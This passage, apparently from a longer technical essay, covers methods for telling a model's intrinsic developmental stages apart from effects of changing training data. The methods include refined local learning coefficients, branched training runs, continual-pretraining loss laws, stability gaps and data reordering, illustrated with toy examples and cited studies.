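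A component's coefficient can also change while its own weights stay fixed. With the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ and $w_2=0$, the coefficient of $w_2$ is 0 when $w_1=0$ and 1/2 when $w_1=1$. A rise in one component's curve therefore does not prove that training changed that component. Comparing its weights at the two checkpoints takes little compute and shows whether they changed.

### A false stage with no weight moved

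Consider a model with two weights, both at zero. On the old data $q_0$ its loss is $w_1^2$, so $w_2$ has no effect. On the new data $q_1$ the loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. These are the exact LLCs:

| Weights that may vary | Old data, $q_0$ | New data, $q_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/2 | 1 |
| Only $w_1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only $w_2$ | 0 | 1/2 |

The weights don't change when the stream switches from $q_0$ to $q_1$, so the LLC on either fixed probe distribution is the same before and after the switch. Computed on incoming data, however, the LLC would double, as if the model had become more complex. The weight-refined LLC would even locate this apparent development in $w_2$, which makes the false stage more convincing.

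Introducing the new data gradually does not make data-driven change easier to tell from learning. If a share $p$ of the data comes from $q_1$, the loss is $w_1^2+pw_2^2$, and the true LLC is 1 for any $p$ above zero, but the estimate rises gradually with $p$. With $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=1$, it is 0.49 with no new data, 0.68 with 1%, 0.92 with 10% and 0.98 with 100%. A developer who phases in the new data over thousands of steps would see a smooth curve that looks very much like learning.

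The LLC also varies across real probe datasets. Wang and colleagues computed the data-refined LLC of a small transformer on abstracts of scientific papers and found that it was highest for mathematics, followed by computer science, physics and economics. If a stream moved from economics to mathematics, an LLC computed on incoming data would rise at the boundary even if training had stopped.

### Five stages on constant data

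Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to divide the training of a small language model into stages. The model is a transformer whose two layers contain only attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a public collection of text, and estimated the LLC on separate text from the same collection. The sampler used the same batches in the same order and the same random noise at every checkpoint, so that differences between checkpoints would not come from randomness in the sampling.

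| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position and learns common short sequences |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token begin to form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None identified |

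An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps predict that the same token will follow it again. For example, once the name "Dursley" has appeared in a text, the model can complete it correctly the next time. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses the same five stages and still lists the main changes in LM5 as undetermined.

The training and probe distributions both stayed constant, so none of these transitions is a measurement change or a data-driven change. In LM3, the loss and the LLC fell together, meaning that the model improved while becoming simpler by this measure. On a changing stream, an observer could easily mistake such a fall in complexity for damage from new data.

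A second model in the same work gives more reason to doubt that reading. Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to fit linear functions from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its LLC fell by 56.4 over two stages, although the data distribution had not changed there either. Over the same period, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on inputs much larger than usual.

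Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off on a logarithmic time axis. The boundaries therefore depend partly on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time axis and how flat the curve must be to count as level. On a stream, it is best to settle these choices before looking up when the data changed, because otherwise it is easy to keep adjusting them until a boundary coincides with the change.

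Repeated runs broadly support the stages. Hoogland and colleagues found LM1 to LM4 with all five random seeds, although late training varied. Wang and colleagues trained three more models in the same way and reported that some runs had no LM3, meaning that the whole model's LLC never fell. The coefficients of one group of heads still began to fall after LM2 in every run, so a stage can be missing from the whole model's curve but visible in its components.

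### What the separate heads add

Wang and colleagues estimated a coefficient for each of the model's 16 heads over the original training run. The curves started similar and then diverged. When they grouped the heads by the shape of these curves alone, the groups matched what the heads do, which is attend to the previous token, attend to the current token, perform induction, or predict *multigrams* (common sequences of tokens that may have gaps). They chose the number of groups by eye, and each layer has only eight heads, so the match is less impressive than it would be in a large model. The same groupings mostly appeared in the other three runs.

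Changing the probe data revealed a difference between the second layer's two induction heads, which Wang and colleagues label 1:6 and 1:7. At the end of training, their coefficients were almost identical on general text, but 1:6 had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. This suggested that 1:6 had specialised in patterns common in code. To check, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and looked at which predictions worsened most. For 1:6, these involved more punctuation and special characters. Its coefficient on code also peaked several thousand steps later than that of 1:7.

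The learning coefficient of head 1:6 rose late in training even though the training distribution was constant, which shows that a component can specialise in one kind of data long after that data first appeared. If someone had added code to the stream halfway through, the rise would have looked like a typical effect of the new data, because it occurred in one head and was strongest on code.

Wang and colleagues also used the predictions of a one-layer transformer as probe data. A one-layer model can learn simple multigrams but not the more complicated patterns that require two layers to work together. On this simpler data, the coefficients of the first layer's multigram heads fell from LM3 on, while those of the second layer's heads rose until LM5 and then fell slightly. All the heads' coefficients on this data declined relative to their coefficients on the full training text.

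They attribute the decline to the first layer's multigram heads, which stopped handling some simple patterns and began to support heads in the second layer. Other tests support this explanation. At step 8,500, for instance, the first-layer head 0:0 was responsible for completing phrases such as "years ago", but by the end of training the second-layer head 1:0 had taken over. This decline occurred without any new material, but on a stream that moves from simple to difficult text, it would look as if the new material had caused the model to forget the old.

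### When the checkpoint is not at a minimum

The LLC's definition requires a local minimum, but most checkpoints from the middle of training are not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates throughout training when the localisation was strong enough, and they describe why this happens as an open problem. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the region around each checkpoint as its own small Bayesian model, which gives the samples a meaning even where the usual definition fails.

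On a changing stream the problem is worse, because a model that has barely seen the new data is usually far from a minimum for it. The two-weight example shows the effect. Suppose the loss on the new data is $w_1^2+(w_2-\delta)^2$, so that $w_2$ should be at $\delta$ but is still at zero. With $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=1$, the estimates for the whole model are:

| Distance still to go, $\delta$ | Estimated LLC on new data |
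|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.98 |

The nearby minimum has a true LLC of 1 throughout. The estimate climbs from below zero to almost 1 as training brings $w_2$ closer to that minimum, because the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, and the difference in loss shrinks with each checkpoint. On a chart, this would look like complexity growing steadily after the new data arrived.

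If the samples reach a region where the loss is lower, this error reduces the estimate by $n\beta$ times the drop in loss. Hoogland and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 21.7, so a drop of 0.07 would lower the estimate by about 1.5, nearly as much as the entire fall in LM3. A negative estimate is an obvious warning, since a true LLC can't be negative. A positive estimate can be too low for the same reason, so researchers should also plot the loss along each chain and treat the estimate as suspect if the loss dips below the checkpoint's.

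The same problem can occur with old data after the training data switches. As training on new data moves the model away from its minimum for the old data, the sampler may move partly back toward that minimum, which lowers the estimated coefficient on the old data. If the loss on the old data has risen at the same time, a falling coefficient is weak evidence that the model has become simpler.

Stronger localisation keeps the samples near the checkpoint, but the estimate may then depend little on the loss. Ji and colleagues encountered both problems in Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. Under standard settings, sampling moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When localisation was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the pull toward the checkpoint, not the loss.

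They therefore restricted the samples to a region where the predictions stay nearly the same, and replaced the usual loss with the divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the altered model. That divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum on any probe data. This suits a stream because the method works even on data the model has not learned yet. But it measures how tightly the model's own predictions constrain its weights, whether or not those predictions are right, so its curves shouldn't be plotted with those from the usual loss as if they showed the same quantity.

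### How far to trust the numbers

Lau and colleagues accurately estimated the learning coefficients of deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which the true values are known from theory. The true values for transformers are unknown, so Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the sizes. They think that if one head has a higher estimate than another, its true coefficient is probably higher too.

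Estimated LLCs can even be in the wrong order when the losses differ greatly in steepness. With $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, the estimate is 0.23 for a loss of $w_1^2+w_2^2$ and 0.48 for a loss of $100w_1^2$ with $w_2$ unused, while the true values are 1 and 1/2. The losses on two probe sets can differ in steepness like this at a single checkpoint, so following one component on one probe set over time is safer than comparing estimates between probe sets, although steepness can also change during training.

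The sampler settings must stay the same along a curve. Wang and colleagues found that the fall in LM3 flattened out on several probe sets, and on others ran from step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500. They attribute these differences mainly to raising $n\beta$ from 23 to 30, not to the data. Retuning the sampler when a new data mixture arrives could likewise make a small stage appear in the curve or disappear from it.

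Settings that work at the end of training can give divergent estimates early on, which makes it hard to keep one setting for a whole run. Hoogland and colleagues tuned their settings on the final checkpoint and then checked them on earlier ones. On a stream, those checks should include checkpoints just before and just after each change of data. Recomputing the whole curve with a second setting helps test whether a transition is real, since a real one should still appear after a modest change in $\gamma$ or $n\beta$.

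### Reading the curves on a changing stream

Suppose a developer adds code to a stream of general text at step 20,000, and an LLC curve starts to rise soon afterwards. At every checkpoint, a researcher would compute coefficients on the old mixture, the new code, and the mixture the model was training on at that step. The first two datasets should stay fixed across checkpoints. The researcher should compute coefficients for the whole model and for its individual components, using the same sampler settings throughout.

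If the curve on the current mixture jumps at step 20,000 and the two fixed curves do not, the jump comes from a change in the measurement. The other patterns are suggestive evidence only.

If the learning coefficient on code starts to rise after step 20,000 in a few heads, while the coefficient on the old data stays level, this suggests that the new data caused the rise. We would expect this pattern if the model were developing new mechanisms for code. Head 1:6 is a counterexample, because its curve on code separated from its neighbour's while the training distribution stayed the same.

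A rise that began before the switch suggests intrinsic development, especially if it appears on both old and new data, but the new mixture may still have steepened or prolonged it. Agreement between probe sets is limited evidence, because a broad change in the model will probably show up on almost any text, whatever caused it. On most of the text that Wang and colleagues tried, apart from programming languages, the whole-model curve looked like the original curve shifted vertically.

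If many components shift together when the learning rate or batch size changes, the schedule may be the cause, although a new data mixture can also affect every component at once. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with various settings and found lower local learning coefficients (LLCs) with higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Each run kept its settings constant, so the experiment does not show how quickly the LLC responds to a change partway through training.

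Comparing components helps to remove such common shifts. Subtracting the curve of 1:7 from that of 1:6 cancels anything that moves both by the same amount. Ji and colleagues followed a measure related to the LLC, the average curvature of the divergence between predictions, through 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's curvature correlated with changes in how much the model depended on that component for matching brackets (median partial rank correlation 0.51). Much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model. Without comparing components, a researcher could mistake that trend for the development of one head. Still, subtraction cannot remove a learning-rate effect that is stronger in one head than in another.

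A falling coefficient on old data has at least three possible explanations. The model may be forgetting what it knew, a task may be moving from one component to another, as happened with "years ago" in the small transformer, or there may be sampling error because the checkpoint is no longer near a minimum for the old data. The loss on the same data helps to distinguish between them. If the loss stays level while one head's coefficient falls and another's rises, the task has more likely moved between heads than been forgotten. If the loss rises, sampling error has to be ruled out before the LLC can provide any evidence beyond the loss.

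These patterns don't prove a cause, because every curve comes from a single run. But the coefficients narrow down where a change occurred and which data it affects, so a later experiment can take much less work because the researcher knows which heads and probe sets to watch.

A brief search in December 2026 found no published work that applies refined LLCs to a stream whose distribution changes during training. The closest was *Patterning* (2026), which aims to influence the LLC and uses a related measurement, susceptibility, to connect data with a model's internal structure. *Math for AI safety* reports that LLC jumps have so far been tracked through training only in relatively small networks, with preliminary validation. Using refined LLCs to diagnose changes on a stream is therefore a proposal based on experiments with constant data. Testing it on the small transformer would take little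 compute. The model could be retrained with extra code in its data from step 20,000 onward, to see whether the LLC curve of its code-specialised induction head differs from the one on constant data.

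## Branching a run to compare old data with new

If a model's score on fixed probe data rises after a new mixture enters the stream, a researcher can test whether the mixture caused the rise by training twice from the last checkpoint before the change. One branch continues on the old distribution and the other switches to the new one. The researcher trains both for the same number of steps with the same settings, then scores them on the same probe sets. The gap between their scores estimates the effect of the new data over those steps. The change in score from the checkpoint to the end of the old-data branch estimates intrinsic development.

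The two branches share all training before the split, so they start with the same weights and abilities. Training two models from random weights, one on each distribution, would instead show what the model would be like if it had never trained on the old data.

### Four branches for data and schedule

Developers often change the learning rate or the input length at the same step as the data. Four branches from the same checkpoint cover the possible combinations:

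| | Unchanged schedule | Changed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | $Y_{00}$ | $Y_{01}$ |
| New data | $Y_{10}$ | $Y_{11}$ |

Each $Y$ is a branch's score on one fixed probe set after the same number of steps. If $Y_{\text{start}}$ is the checkpoint's own score, the change in the branch with new data and a changed schedule splits into four terms:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{intrinsic} &= Y_{00}-Y_{\text{start}}\\
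\text{data} &= Y_{10}-Y_{00}\\
\text{schedule} &= Y_{01}-Y_{00}\\
\text{interaction} &= Y_{11}-Y_{10}-Y_{01}+Y_{00}
\end{aligned}$$

The terms add up to $Y_{11}-Y_{\text{start}}$. The interaction is the part of the change that appears only when data and schedule change together. No neutral way exists to divide the interaction between data and schedule, so it is better to report the effect of the data under each schedule. This effect is the data term under the unchanged schedule and $Y_{11}-Y_{01}$ under the changed one, which is the data term plus the interaction.

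A developer who changed the data and schedule together already has $Y_{11}$ from the real run. The difference between $Y_{11}$ and $Y_{00}$ is the sum of the data, schedule and interaction effects, which cannot be separated using these two results alone. Comparing $Y_{11}$ with a third branch that uses the old data and the changed schedule gives the effect of the new data under the schedule the developer used. A developer who only needs that effect can skip the fourth branch, which uses the new data and the old schedule.

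### What to keep identical

Every branch should start with a copy of the optimizer's state, which is easy to overlook. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each update.

Resetting the optimizer can make the loss jump even when the data doesn't change. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, trained 405-million-parameter models on three successive samples from SlimPajama, a large English text collection. Each sample had 100 billion tokens and the same distribution. Two of the schedules kept the learning rate constant across the boundaries between samples, but the loss still rose sharply at each boundary because the team had reset the optimizer. It then recovered at once.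 If the real run reset its optimizer when the data changed, the reset should be counted as part of the changed schedule. Many public checkpoints contain only the weights, and a researcher who starts from one has to reset the optimizer in every branch, so that all of them have the same jump.

The branches should also match in batch size, input length, tokenizer and any limit on gradient size. If the developer had planned to lower the learning rate gradually, the branches with the unchanged schedule should follow that plan.

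The old-data branch needs text from the old distribution that the model has not trained on. If it repeats earlier text while the other branch gets fresh text, the comparison mixes the effect of changing the distribution with the effect of switching from repeated to fresh examples. The branches can also differ by chance, and repeating one with another random seed gives an idea of how much.

### A law for the loss after a switch

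Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) studied this comparison systematically in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained models with 106 million, 594 million and 1.7 billion parameters, not counting token embeddings. The models started on FineWeb, a collection of filtered web text, and switched to Knowledge-Pile, which concentrates on specialised knowledge. The team measured the loss on held-out text from both datasets throughout training.

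Wang and colleagues compared the loss after the switch with two reference curves, which they call hidden because the switched run does not show them. Both curves come from models trained with the same learning-rate schedule as the switched run. One model stays on FineWeb, which makes it an old-data branch, and the other trains on Knowledge-Pile from the beginning. After the switch, the loss leaves the FineWeb curve and moves toward the Knowledge-Pile curve, which they expect it to reach with unlimited training.

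They describe the path with this law:

$$L=L_{\text{base}}+B\left[1-(1+ES)^{-\beta}\right].$$

The first part covers ordinary progress and the learning-rate schedule:

$$L_{\text{base}}=L_0+A\,(S_{\text{pt}}+S)^{-\alpha}-C_1R_{\text{pt}}-C_2R.$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $L$ | Loss on held-out text from one of the two collections |
| $S_{\text{pt}}$, $S$ | Sum of the learning rates of all steps before and after the switch |
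| $R_{\text{pt}}$, $R$ | Amount of learning-rate decline ("annealing") before and after the switch |
| $L_0$ | Loss that training at a constant rate would approach |
| $A$, $\alpha$ | Size and speed of ordinary improvement |
| $C_1$, $C_2$ | How much a falling learning rate lowers the loss, before and after the switch |
| $B$ | Shift in the loss after unlimited training on the new data |
| $E$, $\beta$ | Speed of that shift |

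$R$ is the sum, over all steps, of a weight for each cut in the learning rate. The weight starts at the cut's full size and shrinks by 0.1% per step, so a cut lowers the loss gradually over the next few thousand steps. Each held-out set has its own fitted constants. $B$ is positive on FineWeb, because the new data raise the loss there, and negative on Knowledge-Pile.

The second part of the law, the shift term, is the effect of the new data. It starts at zero at the switch and changes quickly at first, then more and more slowly. To see whether it depends on the model's development, Wang and colleagues switched to the new data at several points in pretraining, with a constant learning rate. They subtracted the FineWeb reference curve from each run's curve and plotted the differences against the number of steps since the switch. The resulting curves overlapped, and they also nearly coincided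 across the three model sizes.

The new data therefore had about the same effect on average loss whenever they arrived. The fitted law explains 99.4% of the variance in the FineWeb losses and 99.9% for Knowledge-Pile, and it predicted losses under schedules not used for fitting. But the evidence for overlap is a visual comparison of curves, the law has no theoretical derivation, and the largest model was small by current standards.

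The law is a sum, which could suggest that data and schedule don't interact. They do, because $S$ depends on the learning rate. If the changed schedule has the sum $S'$ instead of $S$, the shift term contributes

$$B\left[(1+ES)^{-\beta}-(1+ES')^{-\beta}\right]$$

to the interaction in the four-branch design. With a higher learning rate, the same number of steps on new data moves the loss further. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are a second source of interaction, because a falling learning rate lowers the loss by different amounts on different training data.

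Real streams often change only partly, and the law is less reliable in those cases. Wang and colleagues extended it to runs that keep some old data, a practice called replay. In their fit for FineWeb, the shift is proportional to $1-e^{-3.24p}$, where $p$ is the share of new data. By this formula, keeping 5% old data would reduce the shift by less than 1%. Ibrahim and colleagues found a far larger effect when they switched a 405-million-parameter model from the Pile, an older collection, to SlimPajama. The loss on the Pile was 2.17 before the switch and ended at 2.44 without replay and 2.23 with 5% replay, so replay prevented most of the rise. The two studies used different collections, but their results differ enough that a researcher should run the branch instead of relying on the formula.

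### From loss to abilities and circuits

Average loss can hide large changes in a small part of what a model does. If new data lower the loss by one unit on 1% of tokens, the average falls by only 0.01. Loss curves that appear to overlap could easily differ by that much.

Ibrahim and colleagues' largest models, with 10 billion parameters, show that models with similar losses can differ in ability. One was trained on the Pile and SlimPajama mixed together, and another on the Pile first and then on SlimPajama with 5% replay. Their average losses were 1.87 and 1.89, and their averages over 13 test scores were 48.0 and 47.7. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, the first model scored 37.8% and the second 28.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody could have predicted this gap from the losses. The team suspects that the limited amount of training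 data explains it, though part of it may be chance, since each result comes from a single run.

Theory also gives a reason to doubt that the effects of the data and the learning rate simply add. In the two-layer linear network from the beginning, a mode that the network has barely learned grows by a factor of $e^{2st/T}$ in time $t$, where $s$ is its strength in the data and $1/T$ is the learning rate. Doubling either $s$ or the learning rate doubles the exponent. Doubling both quadruples it, whereas adding the two separate effects would predict only a tripling. Even on a logarithmic scale, the interaction is as large as all the growth that would have happened without either change.

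The timing of the switch can matter for abilities as well. In the linear network that learned about animals and plants, extra weight on "dog" first helped with "sparrow" and later hurt. This is compatible with a constant shift in average loss if improvements on some examples offset declines on others. Circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular task, are even less closely related to the loss. The small transformer completed "years ago" with one head early in training and another at the end, and such a change can leave the loss on those phrases the same.

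Additivity in loss is therefore weak evidence for additivity in abilities, and almost none for additivity in circuits. Wang and colleagues measured only loss. A direct test would be to start branches at several checkpoints, score individual skills in each branch, and compute the refined learning coefficients of the components. If the data term for a skill differed between starting points while the loss curves overlapped, the law would hold for loss but be a poor guide to how the skill developed.

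### Raising the learning rate on unchanged data

In the early 2020s, developers usually let the learning rate fall to about a tenth of its peak by the end of pretraining. To continue training on new data, they raised it again, a step called re-warming. The loss on the old data then rose, and it was natural to attribute this to the new data.

Gupta, Thérien and colleagues checked this with an additional branch in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023). They re-warmed Pythia 410M, an open model trained on the Pile, on another 50 billion tokens of the Pile, and the loss rose there too. In their experiments on SlimPajama, higher new peak learning rates had led to larger rises in loss, and re-warming on the Pile had a similar effect.

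They also plotted each model's perplexity on the Pile against its perplexity on SlimPajama. The points lay along a straight line when training continued on the Pile, as if the model had left a minimum and returned by the same path, but not when it continued on SlimPajama. Plotting two probe sets against each other can therefore help distinguish a disturbance caused by the learning rate, which affects both together, from a change of data, which affects them differently. This is only one example with two similar datasets, so such a plot offers only suggestive evidence.

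Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the control with their 405-million-parameter model and reported how far the loss on the Pile rose above its starting value:

| Peak learning rate after re-warming | Highest rise, continuing on the Pile | Highest rise, switching to SlimPajama |
|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-4}$ | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| $6\times10^{-4}$ | 0.20 | 0.45 |

In the control, raising the learning rate alone made the loss on old data rise. Without the control, a researcher would have attributed the full 0.35 to the new data. With these settings, changing the data added 0.25 to the highest rise. Doubling the peak learning rate added 0.10 on either collection, so the data and these two peak rates have no visible interaction.

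Both runs in each row had a raised learning rate, so the difference of 0.25 corresponds to $Y_{11}-Y_{01}$. This includes any interaction between the new data and re-warming, so it is not the data term in the four-branch formulas. The two losses may also have peaked at different steps, in which case 0.25 is not the gap at any one step. The share of the rise that comes from the schedule changes from 29% to 44% between the two rows, so it is not always about 30%.

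The control has other weaknesses. The team used a single random seed and reset the optimizer in both branches, which itself disturbs training. The Pile data was a fixed subset of 300 billion tokens that the model had already trained on once, so the Pile branch apparently repeated old text, while the other branch received a new collection with only partial overlap. Some of the 0.25 may come from that difference.

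The models were also slow to recover from this rise after re-warming, even on the Pile. A long period of higher loss after a boundary therefore does not prove that the new data caused it.

### Drops at a boundary without a new distribution

Even when the learning rate and optimizer are controlled, old abilities can collapse briefly when a new part of the stream begins. De Lange and colleagues named this drop and recovery the stability gap. In one experiment, a network learned 20 groups of image classes in order while replaying some earlier images. Its accuracy on an earlier group fell, on average, to a low of 0.5% when tested after every update, but testing only every 1,000 updates showed a low of 3.6%. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9%. The researchers also found that the gap grows as successive tasks become less alike, so its size gives some information about the data.

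The gap appears even when all the old data stay in the stream, so forgetting for lack of old data can't be its only cause. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) trained a network on five image tasks, adding each new task to all the data so far. Accuracy on the first task fell steeply whenever a task was added, and then recovered. They attribute this to the route gradient descent takes. The weights before and after training on the added task may both be good for the old task, and a path of low loss probably connects them, but the updates pass through a region where the old task's loss is high.

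*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) extended the result to agents that learn from rewards. Four algorithms learned to balance a pole in three versions of the same task, which differed only in how the program encoded the pole's position and motion. After each switch, the agent practised every version so far in equal proportions. In experiments with 50 random seeds, each algorithm's performance on an earlier version dropped sharply after at least one switch. The drop remained when the researchers kept the optimizer's state and the stored experience, so resetting them cannot be the only cause.

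Pusch and colleagues also tested models whose weights lay on the straight line between the checkpoints before and after a switch. For two of the algorithms, these models performed close to the level of the checkpoints, even though performance had fallen sharply during training. For the other two, performance also dropped along the line. Interpolating between saved checkpoints can therefore miss a drop in performance that happened between them.

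Neither experiment removes the change of distribution, because adding a task changes the mixture. In *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025), new classes arrived in groups. The stability gap was largest at the first switch, where the new group doubled the variety of the data, and smaller at later ones. On a set of animal and vehicle images, it nearly vanished while animals were arriving and came back when more vehicles did. The gap therefore depends on what is in the data, even though all the old data are still included.

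Chunking experiments do remove the change of distribution. When Lee and Storkey trained on ten identically distributed chunks in turn, test accuracy fell suddenly at the start of each chunk on two of their three image datasets. On the third, the drops were visible only with replay. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* also cites earlier work that found the stability gap with identically distributed tasks, and other work that found it in the continued pretraining of language models.

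Lee and Storkey suspect that the network fits each chunk too closely. They trained for 50 or 100 passes over every chunk, until the loss on it was very low. The next chunk then has a high loss, which causes large updates that erase part of what the network knew. Language models usually go through most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to overfit. Ibrahim and colleagues' results on three SlimPajama samples support this. Apart from the brief jump after each reset, the models with a constant learning rate forgot almost nothing at the boundaries. Training that repeats a small, high-quality collection many times is closer to the image experiments.

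Training on separate chunks also causes a lasting loss of accuracy. In Lee and Storkey's experiment with 100 image classes, it accounted for about half of the accuracy lost when each chunk contained new classes. The share was 47% on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs.

Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation* that forgetting explains only part of this disadvantage. They split a 100-class image dataset into four identically distributed chunks and compared four ways of training. To judge what a network had learned, they froze it and trained a simple classifier on its internal features, using all the images.

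| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One chunk after another | 64.6% |
| One chunk after another, combining saved copies from every stage | 70.4% |
| Each new chunk together with all earlier ones | 74.3% |
| All data together from the start | 75.2% |

The combined copies cannot forget, because each one stays as it was at the end of its chunk. They did 5.8 points better than the final network alone, which is an estimate of how much that network lost by forgetting. They were still 3.9 points behind the network trained on the chunks together. Hess and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to *co-observation*: some features become useful only when a network has to fit different examples at the same time, so a network trained on those examples separately never learns them.

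The result held for a second image collection and for two methods that train without labels. Its weak point is that the combined copies may not match an ideal network, which would forget nothing and also build on what it already knows. To address this, Hess and colleagues made the copies from networks trained to retain more, and the gap remained. They tested only images, and they leave open how far the result applies to models with billions of parameters.

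These findings affect how to build the old-data branch. If the new data arrive as a separate block that the model goes through several times, the old-data branch should use a block of old data of the same size, with the same number of passes. Otherwise the data term includes the harm from dividing the stream into blocks. If the new stream mixes old and new examples in each batch, some of the benefit may come from training on them together. A branch that trains on the same examples in separate blocks would help measure that part.

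### The cost of branches and the danger of stopping early

One of the four branches is usually the run the developer wanted anyway, so the design adds three. For Olmo 3, three extra branches, each as long as its midtraining, would take 300 billion tokens in total, about 5% of its pretraining. Following each branch for a trillion tokens would raise that to about half. Branching therefore takes little extra compute for brief phases but a lot for slow changes, and repeating every branch with several seeds multiplies the amount.

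Short branches save compute, but they favour effects that appear early. Under the continual-pretraining law, the shift starts fast and slows down. With the fitted value of about 99 for $E$, a constant learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ and a $\beta$ of 0.5, invented for illustration, half of the shift happens within about 150 steps, but 90% takes about 5,000. A researcher who stopped after 150 steps would find a clear effect but underestimate its final size by half.

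The direction of the effect can also change during a run. Wang and colleagues describe runs in which the loss on old data rises after a switch and later falls below its starting value, which can happen if the model had little pretraining or the new data resemble the old. They call the time until the loss returns to its starting value the turning length. A branch shorter than that would show only harm. Even if the loss does return to its starting value, the new data may still have done harm, because the old-data branch may have improved in the meantime.

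Gupta and colleagues found that a model with a constant low learning rate had the lowest loss on the new data for the first 100 billion tokens of training on SlimPajama, but the re-warmed models had overtaken it by 240 billion tokens. However, Ibrahim and colleagues found that differences between amounts of replay appear soon after training starts, and they recommend short trials to choose how much replay to use.

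Delayed abilities are the hardest case. In the linear network, a relation with strength 3 that enters the data late takes about $1.33\,T$ to reach half its final strength, and at $0.5\,T$ it is still below 1% of its final strength. If both branches ended at $0.5\,T$, their outputs would be nearly identical, although the new data had already made the relation about 20 times as strong as at the switch. Measuring loss instead of accuracy would hardly help. A measurement inside the network would show the growth, but only if the researcher knew which pattern to look for.

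Before seeing any results, a researcher should decide how long to run the branches. They should plot the gap between the branches throughout, measuring often just after the switch. If the gap is still widening at the end, the branches need to run longer, which is possible only if their weights, optimizer states and unused data still exist. If no gap has appeared, the researcher should report how long the branches ran, as in "no effect within 50 billion tokens", because an ability might still have emerged at 80 billion.

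## Reordering the same data and varying random seeds

A branch tests one change in the data. To test whether the order of the whole stream matters, researchers train a model from the beginning on the same examples in a different order, with the same schedule. If a stage occurs at the same step in both runs, the order of the data did not cause it. The data determine at least the stage's timing if it moves with the examples.

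The two-layer linear network shows this exactly. Suppose training lasts $5T$ and one relation, with strength 1, is in the data throughout. A second relation, with strength 3, is in only one block, which lasts $2.88T$. Outside that block, the second relation's inputs have no consistent relation to its outputs.

| Order | First relation half learned | Second relation half learned | Second relation's strength at the end |
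|---|---|---|---|
| Block last | $3.45\,T$ | $3.45\,T$ | 3.00 |
| Block first | $3.45\,T$ | $1.33\,T$ | 0.22 |
| Shuffled | $3.45\,T$ | $2.16\,T$ | 1.73 |

Moving the block from the end to the front shifts only the second relation. The network then trains for $2.12\,T$ without that relation and loses 93% of it, although by the end it has trained on the same data as in the other orders.

Reordering leaves the schedule alone, so a stage that keeps its place could still be schedule-driven.

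### Three ways to change a rerun

| What changes | What stays the same | What a stage that keeps its place rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Every batch | A peculiarity of the starting weights |
| Random shuffle | Initial weights and the mixture at each step | A peculiarity of certain batches |
| Sorted order | Initial weights and the set of examples | The order in which kinds of data arrive |

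The data may still have caused a stage that appears across random seeds, because changing the initial weights leaves the stream unchanged. Reshuffling the data within each part of the stream doesn't rule this out either. Testing whether the kind of data caused the stage requires reordering the parts or changing the mixture.

Sorting has two complications. Most schedules lower the learning rate over time, so an example that moves from early to late also has a smaller effect on the weights. Two runs with different orders have also covered the same examples only at the end, so at any earlier checkpoint they differ in which examples the model has trained on as well as in their order.

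*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) describes a control for this second problem. The researchers took three runs on sorted data that peaked partway through training, collected the data each had used up to its best checkpoint, shuffled it and trained again. The shuffled versions beat ordinary training on randomly ordered data, so part of the benefit came from which examples the model had received. The sorted versions did better still, which suggests the order also helped.

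### Dividing a run into phases

To compare whole runs, researchers need a way to divide them into phases that doesn't depend on one test. Two studies of the Pythia models used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which training is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical measurements.

For each checkpoint $t$, the researchers calculate a list $x_t$ of 14 statistics of the weights. Nine describe the spread of the weights and biases (the constants that a network adds in each layer), such as their average, median and variance. The other five describe what the weight matrices do, for example how strongly they can stretch an input. If $z_t$ is the state at checkpoint $t$, the model assigns a run of $N$ checkpoints the probability density

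$$p(x,z)=\pi_{z_1}f_{z_1}(x_1)\prod_{t=2}^{N}A_{z_{t-1}z_t}f_{z_t}(x_t).$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probability of starting in each state, and $A$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another. For each state $z$, $f_z$ is a 14-dimensional bell curve with its own centre and spread.

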